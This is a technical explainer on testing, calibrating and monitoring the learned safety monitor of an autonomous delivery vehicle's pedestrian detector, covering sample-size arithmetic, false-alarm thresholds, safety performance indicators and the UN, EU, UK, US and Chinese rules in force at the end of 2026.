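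Errors become harder to collect as the detector improves. The delivery vehicle's detector fails on one pedestrian in 1,000, so collecting 299 failures requires encounters with about 299,000 pedestrians. If a pedestrian crosses the vehicle's path every ten hours, that is about three million hours of driving, or just over eight years for 100 vehicles working ten hours a day. With a detector ten times better, it would take 82 years. By then the developers would have replaced the detector many times, and errors from the old versions would be weak evidence about the new one.

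A better detector allows a less demanding claim for the monitor if the target for the whole vehicle stays at one failure in 10,000 pedestrians. If the detector fails on one pedestrian in 1,000, the monitor may miss one in ten of those failures, and the test takes 29 failures and so 29,000 pedestrians. If the detector fails on one in 2,000, the monitor may miss one in five, and the test takes 14 failures and so 28,000 pedestrians. Both tests take about as much driving as testing the detector and monitor together as a single system, so testing the monitor separately saves driving only if the team can get detector failures from somewhere other than ordinary traffic.

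### What simulated and degraded data can replace

Developers can create failures by deleting boxes from the detector's output, degrading real images or simulating whole scenes. Deleting a box is a good way to test whether the vehicle detects that a tracked person has vanished and whether the alarm reaches the brakes. But it is a poor test of a learned monitor that uses the image or the detector's internal activations, because those still come from a successful detection and the monitor would be correct not to flag them.

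Degraded images produce real detector errors, but results for one kind of degradation do not apply to another. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of degradation, each at three strengths, to all their runway images. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

| Degradation | Detector wrong | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Correct outputs rejected by OOD monitor | Errors caught by OMS monitor |
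|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% | more than 99% | 12% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Fog, mild | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under mild noise, but only by rejecting nearly every image. Under frosted-glass blur, it missed five errors in six and did slightly worse than chance. A team that tested only with noise could report a perfect catch rate without discovering the failures under blur.

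In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on 35 data sets and report that in some cases it rejected every error. They also define measures for the correct outputs that a monitor rejects. A 100% catch rate should always be checked against these measures, because it means little on its own.

Simulated tests can be more realistic if the real detector runs on the simulated scenes. Cheng and colleagues ran the complete driving software, from perception to control, in their simulation, so the perception errors came from the software itself. A simulator can also place a child behind a parked van thousands of times without endangering anyone. But the detector may fail on a rendered child for different reasons than on a real one, and the monitor may learn to rely on flaws in the rendering.

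A team can compare the monitor's catch rate on simulated failures with its catch rate on the real failures the team has data on. If the monitor catches 95% of the simulated failures but only 18 of 30 real ones (60%), the team cannot use the simulated figure to support the safety case. A close match would be encouraging, but 30 real failures are too few to establish a miss rate of 1%, as the sample-size calculation shows.

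Simulation also doesn't show how often each condition occurs on the road. In the fog example from the previous section, half of the detector's errors happened in fog, and the monitor caught 75% overall. If only 10% of the errors in a simulated test set were in fog, the monitor would appear to catch about 95%. The team needs road data to weight the results correctly. A simulated test set will also lack errors from situations that nobody thought to simulate.

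### False alarms and the choice of threshold

At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives the delivery vehicle 36 false alarms an hour. If every one caused a stop, the vehicle would make 3,600 needless stops in 100 hours, whereas the hazard analysis allowed one.

False alarms are at least easy to measure, because ordinary driving provides the data. About 300 hours without a needless stop would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 hours, if those hours covered the weather and streets of the ODD. FAME's 100 ordinary drives fall well short of this. *Taming Silent Failures* calculates that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of drives, or about two false alarms an hour if each drive lasted a minute.

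Yatbaz and colleagues tested their monitor, which checks the detector's internal activations for signs that the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. They measured how false alarms increase as the monitor catches more of these misses.

| Error frames caught | False alarms on error-free frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
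| 99% | at least 92% |

The delivery vehicle needs to catch 90%, and at that setting this monitor would raise an alarm on most error-free frames. No threshold comes close to meeting both requirements. The test is stricter than the hazard requires in one respect, because a missed parked trailer counts as much as a missed child. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor only as one signal among several. The monitor did better than the detector's own confidence score, which was worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain more missed objects and also more objects the detector is sure about.

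Developers should set the monitor's threshold on separate data before the final test. If they try many thresholds on the test set and report the best result, it will look better than the monitor's performance on the street. They should also derive the threshold from the hazard analysis. Common summary scores such as F1, which balances precision against recall, do not reflect how much worse a missed pedestrian is than a needless stop.

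### Combining alarms over time

Braking only after several alarms in a row could reduce needless stops. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.1% of images, three in a row would happen about once in 28,000 hours. But a shadow that looks like a person in one image usually looks like one in the next. If the 36 false alarms an hour came in six runs of six, a rule requiring three in a row would still allow six needless stops an hour.

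The rule also delays real alarms, often by more than the two metres the vehicle travels during two extra images. If the monitor flags each dangerous image independently with a probability of 90%, it flags the first three in a row only 73% of the time. In the other cases, the vehicle brakes even later.

Yatbaz and colleagues instead trained the monitor on sequences of frames. With four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, the false-alarm rate at a 95% catch rate fell slightly, from 82% to 76%. Their data have only two frames a second, so the result may differ for a camera that records ten.

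### Conformal prediction and its condition

Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit, without any assumption about how the model works. Applied to missed alarms, it has four steps:

1. Collect n independent errors of the detector that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the monitor's score for each one, where a higher score means more danger.
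3. Choose the acceptable miss rate α, and let k be α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and raise an alarm at that score or above.

With 99 errors and α = 10%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the ten lowest places fall below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

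This guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of errors that the team might have collected. With 99 errors and α = 1%, the threshold is the lowest score in the set. The chance that this threshold has a true miss rate above 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 errors, the same number as before, so conformal prediction does not avoid the sample-size problem. It also sets no limit on false alarms. If one of the errors has a score typical of harmless images, the threshold may be so low that the vehicle hardly moves.

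The more serious difficulty is that future errors must resemble the ones used for calibration. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of assumption the "closed-world assumption" and explains that it fails when a system moves into an open environment. Its examples include a vision model trained on daytime images but used at night, cameras that begin to blur, and more rain or fog than the designers expected.

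In the fog example, the monitor misses half of the errors in fog and one in 200 otherwise. If 10% of the errors in the calibration data are in fog, its overall miss rate is about 5%, below a limit of 10%. If 75% of the errors in November are in fog, the same monitor with the same threshold has a miss rate of 38% that month. Some versions of conformal prediction can reweight the calibration data to account for such a change, but the team has to know how large the change is and have enough foggy examples to reweight.

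Zimmermann and colleagues' results show a similar loss with real images. When they kept their threshold fixed and moved from ordinary photographs to drawings, paintings, tattoos and bad weather, the improvement in the share of people found fell from 20 percentage points to about five, both on average and for bad weather alone. They conclude that the monitor also reaches 85% on new kinds of images, but the average in their table is 34%.

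The condition is least likely to hold when something unexpected happens, such as a man lying in the road, which is also when a monitor is most valuable. If the developers had enough examples of such situations for calibration, they could have used similar examples to improve the detector. The guarantee is more credible when a separate, conventional monitor enforces the limits of a narrow ODD and the detector is the same version that produced the calibration errors.

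## Watching the monitor and updating the safety case after deployment

Tests before release check one version of the monitor against detector errors already collected. After release, the weather changes, developers retrain the detector, and people do things that no test included. Manufacturers need to find out when a claim in their safety case is no longer true, preferably before anyone is hurt. ANSI/UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose.

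### What counts as an indicator

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that comparing the two supports or refutes. The fact that one camera misses 1% of pedestrians is not an SPI on its own, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and the streets. Smooth cornering may matter to passengers, but it usually supports no safety claim.

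If an SPI breaches its threshold, the claim needs review, even if nobody was hurt. For example, if the delivery vehicle starts making three needless stops in 100 hours instead of one, the team has to act before a van runs into it. However, Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold, because an indicator detects only some of the ways a claim can fail.

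A runtime monitor has to act within a fraction of a second in one vehicle, whereas many breaches of a safety performance indicator (SPI) show up only in the records of a whole fleet. Suppose 100 delivery vehicles each drive ten hours a day. At an average of one needless stop per 100 hours, the fleet would make about ten a day, but chance alone would produce 18 or more on about one day in 70. With a daily threshold of 18, staff would investigate about five breaches a year that were caused by chance. With a threshold of 22, they would investigate only about one every four years, but if the true rate doubled, the fleet would take about three days on average to reach the threshold.

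### Indicators for the delivery vehicle's monitor

In slides on UL 4600, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) list what SPIs should reveal: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. For the monitor, a first set might be:

| Indicator | Claim it tests | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per hour, counted separately for dry, wet, foggy and low-sun driving | Streets, camera and monitor still resemble those in the tests | A rate well above or below the test rate for that weather |
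| Needless stops | Needless stops do acceptably little harm | More than one in 100 hours, beyond what chance explains |
| Near misses without an alarm | The monitor catches nine in ten of the detector's failures | More than one for every nine genuine catches |
| Fallbacks that failed | Every alarm brings the vehicle to a stop | A single case |

Alarms per hour are the easiest to count, but they give almost no information about missed alarms. In 10,000 hours, the vehicle meets about 1,000 crossing pedestrians and the detector fails on one of them. In that time, the monitor raises an average of about 0.9 genuine alarms and up to 100 false ones. With 100 false alarms, the alarm rate would fall by less than 1% if the monitor stopped catching real errors altogether.

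### Finding missed alarms afterwards

At the tolerances in the safety case, the detector and the monitor both miss the same pedestrian about once in 100,000 hours of driving, or once every 100 days across the fleet, and the vehicle doesn't record the miss. Staff who watched randomly chosen recordings would need to watch about 100,000 hours of video to find one case, so they need a way to select the recordings most likely to contain one.

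Later evidence can reveal what the detector missed. A detector that misses a pedestrian at 20 metres may well detect her at eight. If the vehicle keeps the last few seconds of raw images, software can then trace her back through them and mark each one where she was visible but the detector did not report her. A larger model, too slow to run on the vehicle, can search the recordings overnight, and radar logs may show an object where the camera showed none. Complaints from people on the street can also point to missed detections.

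Ratiu and colleagues add meta-SPIs, which monitor the indicators themselves. One flags any loss that occurred without a breach of a lower-level SPI. Another flags a breach of an SPI high in the argument when no SPI below it was breached. If the delivery vehicle passes half a metre from a pedestrian at full speed, and every indicator for the detector and monitor looks normal, the set of indicators is incomplete.

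All these searches undercount the monitor's misses. If the detector never reports a man lying in the road, at any distance, there is no later detection to trace back from. Suppose the monitor misses two of every ten detector failures and the searches find only one of those two. The records then show eight catches and one miss, a miss rate of 11%, when the true rate is 20%.

The team also has to define a near miss, since there is no widely accepted definition, according to Traffic Technology Today. Definitions often use time-to-collision, which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines as the time left until two road users collide if neither changes course or speed. For a pedestrian 15 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, it is 1.5 seconds.

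### The European Commission's test of two indicators

Near misses are a useful warning only if they are related to crashes. This matters because new UN rules require in-service monitoring and reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). In October 2026, the European Commission presented relevant research to the UN working group on automated driving. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the data came from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

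The Commission tested how well two kinds of measure, distance headway and time-to-collision, separate crashes from normal driving. Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle in front, and time-to-collision is that gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car is ten metres behind a van and travelling 2 m/s faster, its headway is ten metres and its time-to-collision is five seconds. If both travel at the same speed, the headway is still ten metres but no collision is predicted.

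Distance headway achieved an area under the curve of 0.883 and time-to-collision 0.832. The curve plots the share of crashes a measure flags against the share of normal driving it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Headway therefore ranks about 88 in 100 such pairs correctly and time-to-collision about 83, compared with 50 for guessing.

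A single warning is less useful when crashes are rare, even though their rarity does not affect the area under the ROC curve. A measure with an area of 0.883 might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ended in a crash, only about one flagged stretch in 2,500 would be a crash. A team could use such a measure to compare a fleet's driving from month to month, but it would be of very little use for judging any one event.

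The results also come from human drivers and concern the gap to the vehicle in front, not the distance to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compared 33 driving-safety metrics and found no dominant consensus among them. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research company TRL, concludes that the relationship between leading indicators and risk has not yet been established for automated vehicles and cannot be known before deployment. It recommends collecting these indicators alongside outcomes such as collisions, starting as early as possible. The Commission likewise plans to extend its analysis to other data sets and to field data.

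### A running measure of confidence

A breach gives a yes-or-no answer. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, replace it with a degree of confidence that changes as the vehicle drives. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. They are shares of a total n, which adds a constant W to the r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

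n = r + s + W, so b = r/n, d = s/n and u = W/n

W is usually 2, and a larger value means that it takes more evidence to reduce the uncertainty.

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. In operation, a frame violates the SPI if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range, and the software forms a new opinion from every ten frames. Suppose two frames in ten are violations:

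1. The ten frames give a belief of 8/12, or 0.667, with disbelief and uncertainty at 0.167 each.
2. The software adds them to the earlier evidence, making 2,342 favourable observations and 108 unfavourable ones. Belief in the claim slips from 0.9558 to 0.9551.
3. A penalty for the violations then shifts part of the belief to disbelief. In a simplified version of the rule that shifts a share equal to the disbelief from step 1, belief falls to 0.796 and disbelief rises to 0.203.

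With no violations, there is no penalty and belief creeps up to 0.9560.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics would stop after step 2. Herd and colleagues add the penalty so that a violation has an immediate effect even after thousands of good observations. In the simplified version, it would take about 8,700 clean frames, or nearly 15 minutes at ten frames a second, for belief to recover from that one second. Because of the penalty, 0.796 no longer estimates the share of cones that the detector finds. A team could use it to decide when to call in an engineer, but not to calculate safety credit. Herd and colleagues also add uncertainty to the starting opinion to allow for doubts about the test data, which gives field evidence more influence.

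They tried the method in a driving simulator. Confidence dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because some hid others, and then slowly recovered. After a short night-time drive, much of the uncertainty remained. The rule behaved as they intended, but the simulator supplied the true position of every cone, whereas the delivery vehicle's missed alarms would be known only after someone found them. The method also assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, which they are not if the same badly lit cone appears in all of them.

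### Separate records for separate conditions

A single confidence figure can hide poor performance in fog. *CUBICS* describes a method that keeps a separate record for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dusk, and weights the records by how often each combination occurs. The researchers first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates, and the method recovered those rates. They then applied it to a detector's results on 10,000 road images. The table gives the figures for people. Recall is the share of people found, which the method estimates as (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

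| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in one record | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Based on the single record, the detector appears to find about two-thirds of people, with almost no uncertainty. In fog at dawn or dusk it found fewer than a quarter, although 22 cases are too few for a firm estimate. Combining the separate records gives the same overall recall, 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the combined figure reflects the limited evidence from rare conditions.

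A vehicle may be unable to identify its conditions with certainty, so the method can split an observation between records. Suppose the detector misses a person in a haze at dawn, and the vehicle assigns a probability of 0.8 to fog and 0.2 to clear weather. The method then adds 0.8 of a miss to the fog record and 0.2 to the clear-weather record. Estimated recall in fog falls from 6/24 (0.250) to 6/24.8 (0.242).

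Mislabelled conditions are a bigger problem. When the researchers deliberately moved clear-day observations into the fog record, the fog estimate rose. They regard this mainly as a loss of detail, but a few mislabelled observations can change an estimate a lot when the record is small. If 22 clear-day observations (14 people found and eight missed), about half a percent of the total, ended up in the fog record, estimated recall in fog would rise to 0.43. The delivery vehicle's makers could then conclude that fog was much less dangerous than it is.

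For the learned monitor, the same record-keeping would count detector errors, both caught and missed, instead of people. Data on its performance in fog would accumulate very slowly, because the team would first have to find the errors it missed.

### Arguments linked to proofs

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, connect the safety argument to formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a model of the system has a stated property. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slowing down when radiation passes one limit and stopping when radiation passes a second. They checked, among other properties, that each radiation reading leads to the right speed command.

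They wrote a program that reruns part of the verification whenever an engineer saves a change to the listed properties, and rebuilds the corresponding part of the argument. In their wider plan, each claim can also have a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and an estimate of the resources needed to renew its evidence. If confidence drops below the minimum in operation, the claim is reopened for review. After a software update, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and start with those that take few resources to check or are critical to safety.

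Only the design-time part has been built so far, and engineers still insert the labels for later monitoring by hand. The demonstration shows that software can keep an argument consistent with its proofs, but not how well claims are reopened in service. For the delivery vehicle, the approach suits the hand-written code that connects the alarm to the brakes. It could not prove that the monitor catches nine in ten of the detector's errors, because that would require a formal model of the street, which nobody can write.

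### After a breach, and after retraining

Ratiu and colleagues list responses to a breach, from lowering speeds and doing maintenance more often to closing off an area or grounding the fleet. The makers of the delivery vehicle could stop deliveries in fog within an hour. Retraining the detector or the monitor takes longer and invalidates some of the evidence supporting the safety case.

If the developers retrain the detector, the monitor's old catch rate no longer applies, as in the driving simulations of Terrosi and colleagues. If they retrain the monitor instead, the detector's own test results still apply, but the developers need to measure the monitor's catch rate, false-alarm rate and warning distances again. The SPI thresholds may also be out of date. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires teams to consider updating the SPIs when they analyse the effect of a software update,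 and to record which product version each set of SPI data comes from.

Stored recordings reduce some of this work. The team can run the new detector and monitor on every failure the fleet has recorded. But those are the old detector's failures, and the developers probably trained the new one on them, so the team should expect a good result. The team can find new kinds of failure by running the new versions in "shadow mode", in which they process live images on the vehicle without controlling it. Shadow mode can't show how a trip would have continued if the new software had braked.

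### How much past driving still counts

Discarding all earlier driving after a change wastes evidence, and counting all of it may be reckless. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a way to count part of it. In their example, a vehicle has driven through autumn and winter without a failure, and the assessors want to know what this is worth for spring and summer in the same city. The assessors first commit themselves to a few statements:

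- They are 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
- They are equally confident of the same limit for summer.
- They are 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving, which supports this.

Many probability distributions fit these statements. The method uses the lowest confidence that any of them gives to the claim that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. The assessors therefore don't have to defend one exact distribution.

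In the worked example, 200 summer scenarios without a failure gave a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised it to 89.9%. The researchers calculated that those 1,000 could replace about 120 new summer scenarios, so each winter scenario counted for roughly an eighth of a summer one. More winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

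This numerical example uses no data from a real fleet and covers only a change of season, with the vehicle unchanged. The researchers leave software updates to future work. Extending the example to updates will be difficult for a vehicle with a learned monitor, because the third statement would have to be that the new detector and the monitor together are no worse than before. Weather records can support such a statement about summer, but Terrosi and colleagues' experiment shows that better test scores are not enough to support it for a retrained detector. Even without retraining, the example works in only one direction, because a good summer is little evidence of safety in November, when fog and low sun are more common.

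### Who reviews a safety case that updates itself?

An independent assessor reviews a safety case at one point in time. If software then revises the confidence in its claims every second, the vehicle may soon be operating on an argument that nobody has approved. The revisions may also be biased towards higher confidence. Under Herd and colleagues' rule, every group of frames without a violation raises belief. If a fault stopped the cone detector's SPI from registering violations, one hour of driving at ten frames a second would add 36,000 frames with no recorded violation, and belief would rise from 0.956 to 0.997. A monitor's missed alarms have the same effect, because they look like safe driving until someone finds them.

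One reply is that a safety case also escapes review when nobody updates it. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite findings that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error, so an approved argument can go out of date without anyone noticing. Herd and colleagues also point out that their method records which claim each signal affected. Regulators and auditors could use periodic summaries of this record to check how the company handled violations and justified its decisions. Abeywickrama and colleagues would automate updates to low-impact claims and keep manual review for high-stakes ones.

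These replies are convincing only if automatic updates cannot extend what the vehicle may do. Software could safely reopen a claim, lower the speed limit or suspend deliveries in fog, since a mistake would mostly cause delays. A person should decide whether to restore those permissions, using evidence that an assessor can check. Under that rule, the 36,000 false clean frames would improve a graph but would not restore the vehicle's permission to operate in fog.

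In October 2026, the Netherlands presented the UN's AI group with a plan to regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's internal processes, including change control and monitoring in operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, model updates would not need re-approval under this plan. An audit of those processes could confirm that the delivery vehicle's makers retest the monitor after each change to the detector, but someone outside the development team would still have to look at the results.

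## What regulators require at the end of 2026

Where a vehicle drives determines whether and when anyone outside the company examines its learned monitor. European authorities approve a vehicle type before its maker may sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly steps in afterwards. The vehicle laws require the vehicle or its driving system as a whole to do things such as respond to a fault or stop outside the ODD. They generally let the maker choose the method, which can include a learned monitor.

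The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rules | Legal force | Who checks before the vehicle drives |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Still a draft in law until about 30 January 2027 | A national approval authority or its technical service |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established, but binds makers only through national law | Depends on the country |
| China: GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory for new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 | The Chinese authorities |
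| EU: Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | A national approval authority |
| Great Britain: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 | The government, which authorises each type of vehicle |
| United States, federal | Crash reporting is binding; safety-case guidance is voluntary | Nobody, unless the vehicle needs an exemption |
| California | Binding | The Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits |

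### Two UN treaties with different legal effects

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulation, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving. Developing the rules took roughly ten years, according to the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The two sets have much the same content but belong to different treaties.

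UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The June vote did not bring it into force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified members that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. A country that does not object may still announce that it won't apply the regulation at first.

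Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member should start its national process for adopting some or all of the text. A member that concludes it cannot adopt the text gives WP.29 the reason in writing. Makers do not have to comply until a country has put the rules into its own law.

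Under mutual recognition, the authority that grants approval may be the only one to judge the delivery vehicle's monitor. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Switzerland asked during the drafting whether authorities that receive vehicles approved elsewhere also need the required expertise. The British representative replied that only the approving authority does.

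### What a manufacturer has to show under the UN rules

Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. The approval authority therefore spends much of its effort assessing the manufacturer's processes and arguments.

The safety management system is the set of processes the maker uses to manage safety over the life of the driving system. UN News (2026) reports that these systems must undergo audits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the authority or its technical service verifies, among other things, that the maker's safety policy covers governance and the risks of the technology. Under proposed guidance, people who make decisions affecting safety should have suitable qualifications and experience. For the delivery vehicle, this would include whoever sets the monitor's alarm threshold,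 because a threshold that reduces missed pedestrians also increases needless stops.

The safety case must show that the system can do all of the driving safely. The January 2026 draft set the standard as "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group. Proposed guidance treats this as a general concept. Makers may compare the vehicle with data on human drivers or with a description of good driving behaviour. The guidance does not presume that either approach is better, but makers must explain their choice.

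The delivery vehicle's makers would therefore have to relate their target of one failure per 10,000 crossing pedestrians to what a careful driver achieves on the same streets. The UN standard gives no figure for the careful driver's performance or for how much of the target they may assign to the monitor.

Makers must test in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. UN News reports that the simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A maker who uses simulated detector failures as evidence for the monitor must therefore also show that the simulator meets those criteria. In the January draft, the criteria also covered the qualifications of individuals working on the simulation tools, which the Alliance considers too prescriptive.

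Authorities can also run confirmatory tests. These are a good way to check how the brakes respond to an alarm, because testers can trigger one deliberately, but a poor way to check the monitor's catch rate. The detector fails on about one pedestrian in 1,000, so if an authority stages 100 ordinary crossings, there is about a 90% chance that the detector never fails and the monitor has nothing to catch. The authority therefore depends on the maker's data for the catch rate.

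Some of the rules for assessing compliance are unfinished. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no assessment provision and assessment provisions that have no requirement. It raises the question of whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment chapter.

A supplier might want to get a monitor approved separately and sell it to several vehicle makers. The British government and its Vehicle Certification Agency have raised a similar idea for whole driving systems. Separate approval would avoid repeated assessments, but they warn that the requirements are hard to divide and that companies may withhold information from one another. Both problems would be acute for a learned monitor, because its supplier needs the vehicle maker's records of detector failures.

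### Faults, ODD limits and stopping

The UN provision closest to a monitor's job is paragraph 6.1.4.2 of Regulation No. 185, which concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which these words would have no separate meanings and would cover any failure in the system's ability to drive within its ODD. The proposal lists warning signals from other vehicle systems, faults that a driver would notice without a warning signal, and faults inside the driving system.

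On a narrow reading of the paragraph, a snapped camera cable is a fault but a missed pedestrian is not, because the detector is working as designed. The proposed explanation supports a broader reading, in which a detector that cannot find a woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge has failed at part of the driving within the ODD. If authorities accept that reading, a monitor that catches such misses would help the maker comply. On either reading, a crash of the monitor's own software would count as a fault inside the driving system.

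The rules on leaving the ODD give the clearest reason to have a monitor. They distinguish between features that may call on a person in the vehicle to take over and features that may not. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal from the engineering body SAE clarifies that both kinds must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, after it leaves its ODD. To do this at dusk, the delivery vehicle needs an ODD monitor, but not a learned one, because a light sensor with a hand-written rule would be enough.

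The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" for roughly what ISO calls a minimal risk condition. Under proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space. Emergency braking in the lane is therefore a possible outcome, but the maker would have to justify it for the situation. In October 2026, the UK presented a paper on open questions, including how to define the condition and assess its risk.

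Two provisions of the January draft also affect the monitor's design. One stated that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". If the delivery vehicle brakes hard for a shadow and a van hits it from behind, an authority may have to decide whether the monitor's false alarm caused the collision. The Alliance objected that the rule was absolute and asked for a test of unreasonable risk instead.

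The other required a vehicle to stay stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed otherwise, so the monitor could not release the brakes just because the path looked clear.

The scope of "dangerous error" may also widen. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. If the definition included dogs, the monitor's training and test data would need cases in which the detector missed a dog.

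Most of these explanations come from a guidance document that is not final. WP.29 received a version dated 13 November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance explains the requirements "without introducing new obligations" and could be put to a vote in March 2027.

### Retrained monitors and end-to-end driving models

According to a paper before the UN's vehicle working groups, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems under current vehicle rules do not learn on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which needs fresh verification, validation and assessment before the maker releases it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. On that account, the delivery vehicle's makers could not let the monitor adjust its own threshold in each town, at least if the adjustment counts as training.

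Japan has asked the UN experts to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include the difficulty of reproducing the model's behaviour and of finding the cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the problems first, then discuss whether such systems need special requirements, and only then draft amendments.

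A monitor for an end-to-end system may have no separate detector to check. If the driving model outputs only a path, the only sign of a missed pedestrian in that output is a path that passes too close to her. A monitor would then have to evaluate the path or use the model's internal activations.

### Which monitor failures the maker would have to report

The UN rules require reports on events that occur after a vehicle enters service. The January draft included periodic reports and reports on individual occurrences. It classed an occurrence as serious if, for example, it caused an injury that needed medical attention or damage that required a tow truck. Proposed guidance also covers several events that don't involve a collision, which are more useful for judging a monitor.

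The table applies the proposals to the delivery vehicle. The categories come from the proposals, but matching them to events requires interpretation.

| Event | Would the maker have to report it? |
|---|---|
| The monitor's computer fails during a delivery | Probably, if this is a loss of redundancy or reduces the ability to do all the driving |
| The vehicle carries on delivering after dusk | Yes, as operation outside the ODD |
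| The alarm comes, a stop is necessary, and the vehicle fails to stop | Yes, as a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition |
| Detector and monitor repeatedly miss people in low sun, with no collision | Yes, as a repeated departure from the driving requirements, once the maker finds out |
| The vehicle stops successfully, but in a dangerous place | Not as a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition |
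| The vehicle makes one needless stop and nobody is hurt | Probably not |

The first row follows wording described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which also covers hardware failures and degraded computing. The category for operation outside the ODD appears in a separate proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

The fourth row depends most on the maker's honesty and effort. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the proposal behind it covers "systematic or repeated deviations" from the driving requirements, but some cases may reveal an unreasonable risk and need only a single report. A maker who carefully searches the recordings for missed pedestrians might appear to have a less safe fleet than one who never searches and so has little to report.

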